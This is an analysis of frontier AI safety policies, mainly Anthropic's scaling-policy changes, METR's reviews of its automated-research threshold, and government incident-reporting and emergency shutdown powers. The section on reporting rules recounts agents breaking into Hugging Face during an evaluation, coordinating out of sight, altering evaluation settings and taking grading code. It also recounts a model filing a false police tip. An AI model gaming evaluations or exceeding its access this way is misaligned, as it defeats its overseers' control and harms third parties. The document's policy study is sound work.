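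| Pause | If the required safeguards are missing | No further development of a model that stays at critical risk | Put development or release on hold, or add other precautions |

Each company also names the people who decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on risk and on what to build or release. OpenAI's first framework gave the decision to the company's leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group, and let the board reverse it. Under the 2025 version of Google's framework, response plans go to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. In all three companies, insiders decide whether a threshold has been met, and a finding that it has can set their own company's work back by months.

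### Anthropic's first triggers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It described the second and third levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more.

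One aim of if-then commitments was to put pressure on a company's own staff. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the policies as "forcing functions". If a company cannot train its next model without better security, its engineers have a strong reason to improve security quickly. The post's writer had worked on the idea of such policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

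The company soon found it hard to follow its own rules exactly. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that it completed one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In October 2024 it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The same revision weakened one trigger, so that a model that could copy itself and act on its own would prompt more testing instead of stricter safeguards.

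In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time. The company could not tell whether its newest model had passed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Because the safeguards were affordable and Anthropic could still sell the model, a modest probability of danger was enough to justify them.

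Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard.

Anthropic also failed to apply the safeguards everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. The company had made a cautious decision in good time, but nobody noticed for eleven months that part of the execution had failed.

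### Dropping the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

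The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But it found that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that doubtful test results made a weak case for regulation. Finally, the company might not be able to provide the higher levels of protection alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

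Anthropic said that defining the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would defeat their purpose. It instead separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, retains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

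- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Both promises depend on knowing a lot about competitors' unreleased models. The first also requires a clear lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and if he is right, clear leads are uncommon. These conditions may therefore never be met.

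In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap and a risk report every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises the industry, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to doubt the reports' value, because the company disclosed a lot of alarming information that it did not have to. Outsiders can also challenge specific claims in the reports. The February report rated the risk from automated research as very low. The evaluator METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating.

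Critics were not satisfied with reports. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and the organisers cited the dropped commitment. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects to an earlier provision that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. He grants that such a conditional rule is transparent, but points out that it relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm.

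Ambiguous tests do not by themselves justify giving up the promise to pause. Anthropic faced the same ambiguity in May 2025 and took the precaution anyway. The argument about competitors is stronger, because a pause burdens a developer far more than a set of filters does and achieves less if competitors carry on. But every developer can make that argument, and if they all do, no promise to pause will be in place when one is most needed.

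### What counts as twice as fast

The threshold that mattered most in 2026 concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic fears that such systems could make every other danger arrive sooner. Under the July policy, a company determination that either of two conditions holds is enough to meet the threshold:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
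2. It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In the second condition, the earlier rate means both the rate of progress the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.

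The policy illustrates a doubling with a baseline year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so a developer progressing twice as fast would achieve that in one year. If AI doubled only the progress in algorithms, while computing power grew as before, the improvement would be 27-fold (3 × 9), equal to a year and a half of progress at the baseline rate. Researchers could therefore be finding better algorithms twice as fast without meeting the threshold.

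Anthropic reached this definition in stages. The February text described compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It wanted to identify the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that speed up the work further, and it admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

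The July change narrowed the trigger a week before the cut-off date for the next risk report. The threshold was still reachable, since Anthropic declared it met four months later.

### From the August report to the November finding

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in its risk report, its system card and the documents for its stock market listing. The table lists those statements in order, along with METR's review and the later delay.

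| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report, covering the period to 15 July | Not met; leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Share prospectus | The company might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had noticed acceleration late in the past |
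| 5 November | METR's review | July's models had plausibly crossed it already |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Met, on the basis of expectations |
| 30 November | Essay by Amodei | Announces delays as voluntary measures |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models now did so well on its best tests that the scores could hardly rise further. The confidential version expressed more doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic wrote "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

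METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on the confidential version of the report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but considers it plausible that they had crossed what it calls the early-warning threshold. One set of figures in the report implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between that and the threshold of 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, so the figures alone could not settle whether the models had crossed it. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that they had not done so in July.

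In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, compared METR's findings about October with the July policy and concluded that the threshold had already been crossed.

The documents of 9 and 10 November concern different questions, although they appear to contradict each other. The system card assesses one model, whereas the amended prospectus covers Anthropic's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. The words "observe or expect" in the policy allow the second kind of finding. Allowing for expectations is useful because faster progress shows up in a developer's test results only after the developer has done the research behind it. The capital trigger used by American bank regulators, by contrast, moved too late.

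But outsiders cannot easily check a finding that rests on forecasts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. The reason is serious, since publishing a method for faster research could speed up the process that worries METR. But the redactions leave the public dependent on the company's judgement and on a few outsiders it admitted.

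METR at least had better terms in November than in October. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. In November METR also had other confidential data and could tell readers when Anthropic had made it leave something out.

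The published evidence does not show whether July's models had crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic took almost four months to make the determination. If they had not, the company made it before observing the doubling, as an early-warning threshold should allow. Few people would have heard of the finding on the day. Zinner, writing two days later, found it only in the securities filing, with no announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

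### What the policy required and what Anthropic did

Once the threshold was met, the policy called for stronger safeguards but did not require a pause. At this level, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research and to record all critical development work, using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans systematic tests of Claude's alignment, meaning whether its goals and behaviour are what its developers intend. It plans for its own testers to become better at getting round its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. It will report on this work and submit the reports to at least one external reviewer.

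The recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A developer should be able to make a strong case that neither its users, nor thieves backed by a major state, nor its own chief executive could cause a catastrophe with its models, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

Some of its firmer promises also depend on whether a model counts as "highly capable". Anthropic must obtain external review if a heavily redacted risk report covers such a model, but a model counts only if the company concludes that it crosses the research threshold. Anthropic based its November finding on expected progress, and had said the day before that its newest released model did not qualify. The company could therefore meet the threshold without having a model that triggers the review requirement.

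On 30 November Amodei announced measures that went beyond the company's obligations. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had halted general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

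Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling even six weeks "very substantial" when competitors are so close.

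The policy did not compel the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards legislation he proposes, and neither Nolan nor Lotz mentions the threshold. The policy may still have contributed, because the company wanted the extra time mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, and its plan for this threshold covers both. Since April it had also said that it might pause even when no rule required it. But the company also faced other pressures. The critical statement had appeared less than two weeks before, and on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

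There were also rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not breaking encryption.

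The policy as it stood in 2025 would have required Anthropic to provide adequate safeguards or stop training and releasing models, but under the new one it stopped by choice and could decide for how long. Its defenders can point out that it paused even though it was newly listed and had shareholders to please. Its shares rose by about 7% that morning, so the announcement did not lose it investors' support. Still, one voluntary delay is weak evidence that the company would accept a longer one if a competitor were about to overtake it.

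Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, responds to this sort of fatalism by saying that "the labs could choose to stop". Amodei wants legislation to set the pace, and Mowshowitz is talking about the labs as a group, so neither position shows that a promise by one company would be enough.

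### Separate triggers and no shared plan

Mengesha credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers, but finds that each company's plans cover only its own actions. Although developers publish what would make them tighten safeguards, they do not coordinate with competitors, cloud providers and governments on what each would do next. In a crisis, these organisations would either discuss that question for the first time or act without knowing how the others were reasoning.

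Some dangers also fall between the categories in the companies' policies. Mengesha's examples include a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, and a cyber attack that disrupts a research laboratory's biological safety procedures. The current policies have no explicit triggers or response procedures for such cases.

He draws on experiments in which players must together contribute enough money to prevent a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back and sees little point in paying alone. Anthropic gave much the same reason for abandoning its unilateral promise.

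Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

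Companies have reasons to resist specific plans. Vague ones leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors, and a badly chosen trigger could force them into an expensive response to a false alarm. Mengesha thinks that openness might substantially improve coordination even without a legal obligation. The allies who negotiated sanctions before Russia invaded Ukraine gained from knowing one another's plans, which supports his view. But Anthropic had published its trigger and could still redefine it, use confidential evidence to judge whether it had been met, and choose its own response. A bond would make failure to act more expensive only if someone outside the company could decide that the trigger had been met.

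## What governments could trigger on an AI warning

A government could make that decision from outside the company, but it would have to hear of the danger in time, have a legal power that covers it, and be able to carry out its order. As of December 2026, several governments have made incident reporting compulsory, but most American powers to stop a dangerous model are still proposals.

### How soon a government would hear

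California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

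California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If no harm has occurred, a developer has to report a model only if it deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reporting therefore depends heavily on how officials interpret these terms, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California applies the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

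In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Unless the attack hurt someone or did enormous damage, SB 53 would require a report only under its clause on deception. OpenAI could argue that the agents misbehaved during a test, or that trying to learn the scoring did not make a catastrophe more likely. A regulator could answer that the test was meant to measure hacking skills, not to provoke agents into evading OpenAI's controls.

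Congress still heard of the break-in quickly. Members cited it when they introduced a bill on 23 July, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The victim of a break-in can raise the alarm. But OpenAI says five agents also ran commands on its own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A government would probably learn of an intrusion like that only if the company reported it.

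In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little damage, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Neither state's deadline would have shortened that delay much, because each runs from when the developer learns of the incident. Suppose a developer takes 55 days to notice a false tip and then reports it as late as the rules allow. Officials would hear of it on day 70 under California's rule and on day 58 under New York's. The developer would save far more time by checking its agents' activity every day. A false tip that hurt nobody also probably falls outside SB 53's definition, so the company might not have had to report it.

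Some newer proposals would widen what companies have to report. California's governor wants broader incident reporting. An updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover deception by models and penalise companies over near misses, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Near misses are useful indicators because they happen more often than disasters and usually come first. The NORAD errors of 1979 and 1980 were near misses too, and nobody had kept records of the smaller faults that preceded them.

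### Powers already in law

The European Union has powers over AI models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents and evaluate a model. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a Europe-wide risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

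The Act also provides for a warning from outside the companies. An independent panel of scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert allows the Commission to investigate but does not oblige it to restrict the model, so the panel works more like a watch centre than an automatic trigger.

This procedure suits a danger that develops over months. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, about five months after the break-in. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, Europe can withdraw a dangerous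 model from sale but may have no power over one that a developer uses only in its own laboratory.

China has a general emergency system that could cover AI. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. For natural disasters, accidents and epidemics, officials grade warnings in four colours from blue to red, and local governments must take stronger measures at higher levels. The national emergency plan of February 2025 extended this planning to AI security.

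Like the American alert levels, the Chinese arrangement attaches measures to a level before anyone declares it. It also settles which authorities lead a response, which American law mostly leaves open for AI. But a flood warning is based on a measured river height, and the Emergency Response Law specifies no comparable measurement for an AI model, so officials would still have to judge how serious an AI incident was.

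### American proposals

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a "kill switch" for AI models. In September 2026, facing alarm over rogue AI incidents, he revived the idea in an order to state agencies, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The agencies published their recommendations on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists two new powers:

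- The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting their models down, so that they could obey.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

Neither is law. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI developers, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using the powers he already had.

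Supporters also describe the second power differently. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the recommendations for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the governor's summary describes a power to cap it. A ban would apply without any further decision, while an official would have to decide when to impose a cap and how strict to make it, probably while companies argued that their own research fell below the limit.

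Several members of Congress want similar powers for the federal government. In July a bipartisan group introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu of California, says it is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

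On 19 November, three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the bill's wording (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

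Of these federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, but the September Senate draft would override state AI laws. If the Senate draft became law, California could spend 2027 building a shutdown office and then lose the authority to use it.

President Trump's administration has so far relied on cooperation. An order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Participation is voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to stop a launch, according to Tech Times (2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). By October, however, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) was calling the administration's framework a de facto licensing system. The administration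 had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The White House also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The report is therefore due by 12 February 2027. The task force has asked the president's science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models.

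The task force's most practical project is a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is in charge of building it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that the administration will be reluctant to add many. The task force has not said what penalty a company would face for reporting late.

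### What evidence would count

The table sets out the power each government has or wants, and the finding that would allow officials to use it.

| Power | Status in December 2026 | Finding that would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model | Law | A breach of the rules, or serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| China: graded warnings and emergency response | Law | Officials' judgement of how serious an event is |
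| California: order an immediate shutdown | Recommendation | "An emergency" |
| California: cap recursive self-improvement | Recommendation | A risk of catastrophic harm |
| SAFE AI Act: stop a dangerous model | Outline of a bill | A "serious and immediate danger" |
| House bill of July: order a shutdown | Introduced | A system capable of "catastrophic harm" |
| Senate draft of September: block a model | Draft | The model is unsafe |
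| Federal review before release | Voluntary | None; a company offers its model |

None of these is an automatic trigger, because in each case someone would have to make a finding and then choose whether to act. Bureau of AI objects that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgement, not measurements, so whoever holds the power would have to work out under pressure what they mean.

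The wording also affects how early officials could act. A model that could coach a terrorist through making a biological weapon is capable of catastrophic harm from the day its training ends, but it may pose no immediate danger until someone steals it or gets past its filters. The July bill's test could justify a shutdown months before the SAFE AI Act's test would, but it could also apply to a model that its developer keeps well guarded. Requiring a more urgent danger reduces false alarms but leaves officials less time to act.

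A precise number would not necessarily solve the problem. The American rule for failing banks used one and still took effect too late. Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research as a doubling in the pace of progress, but its staff and outside reviewers still could not settle whether July's models had crossed it. A California official deciding when to cap recursive self-improvement would face the same question with less access to the evidence.

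Legislators could instead list events that would create a presumption of danger, such as a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Officials who saw such an event would have to act or publish their reasons for not acting. They could still dismiss a harmless case, but not avoid the question by staying silent, as the Obama administration did after the coup in Egypt.

### Could anyone carry out the order?

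*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power. California's plan to make companies prepare their own shutdown procedures would help if the company was willing and still controlled the model. If the company had lost control, an order to it would achieve little, and the state would need other ways to find and isolate the system.

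Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, set out to identify what a government would need to be able to do. They think that governments usually rank risks by likelihood and then prepare for the worst of them, as Britain did with influenza before Covid-19. AI is a poor subject for this method because experts disagree so widely about what will happen and when. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. The team therefore starts from a varied set of crises and asks which abilities would help in many of them. Its method has four steps:

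1. Researchers collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI and cyber attacks using AI. Within each class they vary three features. For loss of control, these are whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place.
2. They list government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment.
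3. They ask three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario. Does it meet a need? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? They then score its effectiveness and its cost to others from 1 to 3.
4. They apply a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule, for instance, counts the scenarios in which a capability meets a need, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for cost to others.

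Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Raters might judge that cutting off those computers is necessary and can't be improvised, and score it 3 for effectiveness and 2 for cost to others. It would then qualify under both the no-regret rule and a stricter rule that accepts only decisive measures. An emergency meeting of agencies might score 2 for effectiveness, which would satisfy the no-regret rule but not the stricter one.

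The team has so far rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It judged that a government could not improvise 12 of the 13 in time for most crises. Existing institutions seemed better able to cope with biological and cyber attacks than with a loss of control, perhaps because health and cybersecurity agencies already handle similar emergencies.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries help a little in almost every crisis, and they ranked highest under every decision rule except the one that counts only decisive measures. Mobilising institutions was decisive in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment was decisive in 32%, the highest share.

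Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90% chance of being able to use each of the 12, and those chances were independent, its chance of having all 12 would be only about 28%. A government could therefore make progress toward these capabilities and still be unable to respond.

Mengesha and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. They call the collection of assessments underpowered and say they hold the ranking "lightly". Governments have never tried many of these actions, so the effectiveness scores are informed guesses. The team also assumed a generally competent government and did not check what any real one can do. The pilot is good evidence that a small group can apply the method, but weak evidence about which capabilities matter most,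 and it does not specify when a government should use them.

### What to prepare first

RAND's work on loss of control focuses on crises in which people can no longer adequately restrain an autonomous AI system. A plan for this one type of crisis can name the agency that would investigate an escaped model and the companies that agency would have to call. But it would be of limited use in a biological attack, and Mengesha and colleagues criticize such studies for covering one class of threat in depth and leaving out the rest.

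CNAS took a wider view in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), tracing the danger of an AI catastrophe to four sources: new capabilities, unsolved technical safety problems, the use of AI inside complex systems, and the conditions in which companies and countries develop it. A government that followed this approach would study power grids and competition between developers as well as AI models. It would be less likely to overlook a danger, but it would have more to monitor and fewer instructions to follow in a crisis.

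A March 2026 report by Chatham House, a British institute, examined how governments worked together during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyber attack of 2017 and Covid-19. In each case, officials built the networks they needed only once the crisis had begun. Mengesha and colleagues take this as a reason to decide now which institution would lead in each type of AI crisis, and to check which contacts already exist among laboratories, cloud companies and allied regulators.

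It makes sense to build these contacts first, because they cost little and would be useful whether the crisis was an escaped model or an attack on a hospital network. Months of talks helped the allies freeze Russia's reserves within days in 2022. But contacts can't replace legal authority or technical skill. If a cloud company refuses to disconnect a customer, an official who knows its chief executive still needs a law that can compel the company to do it, and engineers who can tell which machines to disconnect. RAND's type of planning is better at revealing such legal and technical gaps.

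Whoever receives a warning must also be able to act on it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU, California and New York all assume an authority can work out what caused a reported incident and contain it, but the reporting duties do not create that ability. A rehearsal could test it cheaply. California's emergency office could take a fictional report of an escaped model, time how long its staff take to reach someone who can order a shutdown, and then ask the company to carry out the order on a test system.

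### Emergencies declared too early

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that governments invoke emergency powers before there is an emergency. Recent American history supports this. In April 2025 President Trump justified tariffs by declaring a national emergency over trade deficits, which the United States had run for decades.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, has already declared AI a national emergency, although only the president can do that. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that Sanders will try again in January, when he will have a Senate majority behind him. His supporters think the danger has already arrived. But a president who accepted such a broad definition of an emergency could use it against a company he disliked or a model whose answers embarrassed him, and millions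 of people might lose a tool they used for work or for finding information.

Broad discretion is a concern even without an emergency. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June order because it relies on wide executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability in the courts. A company can't easily challenge a framework the government hasn't published.

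Defenders of emergency powers reply that legislators can limit these powers with narrow triggers and expiry dates. A law could allow a shutdown only if a model was operating outside its developer's control or was about to cause mass casualties, and the order could lapse after two weeks. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "targeted" authority and due process, which suggests they have similar limits in mind.

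Expiry dates work only if renewal is difficult. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall.

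Reversing the default would be a stronger protection. Some members of Congress have proposed that national emergencies should end after 30 days unless Congress approves them. A shutdown law could work the same way. A court could decide within days whether the evidence justified the order, and the legislature could vote on any longer shutdown. Officials could then act at once on incomplete evidence, but they could not keep a model switched off for months without persuading the court and the legislature.

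A narrow trigger, such as proof that a model has already escaped, may force officials to wait while the model prepares to escape. An order that expires soon would avoid this if officials could issue it on weaker evidence and quickly restore the service after a false alarm. A permanent ban or the seizure of a company's computers is much harder to undo, so it should require stronger evidence and the consent of a court or legislature from the start.

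## Whether advance commitments could keep up with fast AI progress

An order that pauses a model for two weeks is of little use if officials need four months to decide whether to issue it. How much the delay matters depends on how fast models improve in the meantime. An outside estimate of that pace has been available for one developer since November 2026.

### What a delay costs

METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the question, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were very unsure of the figure and said a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not surprise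 them.

Much of the published evidence comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa points out, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fit the data about equally well, give results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic understated its earlier scores or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

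METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluators found no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of computing power or data.

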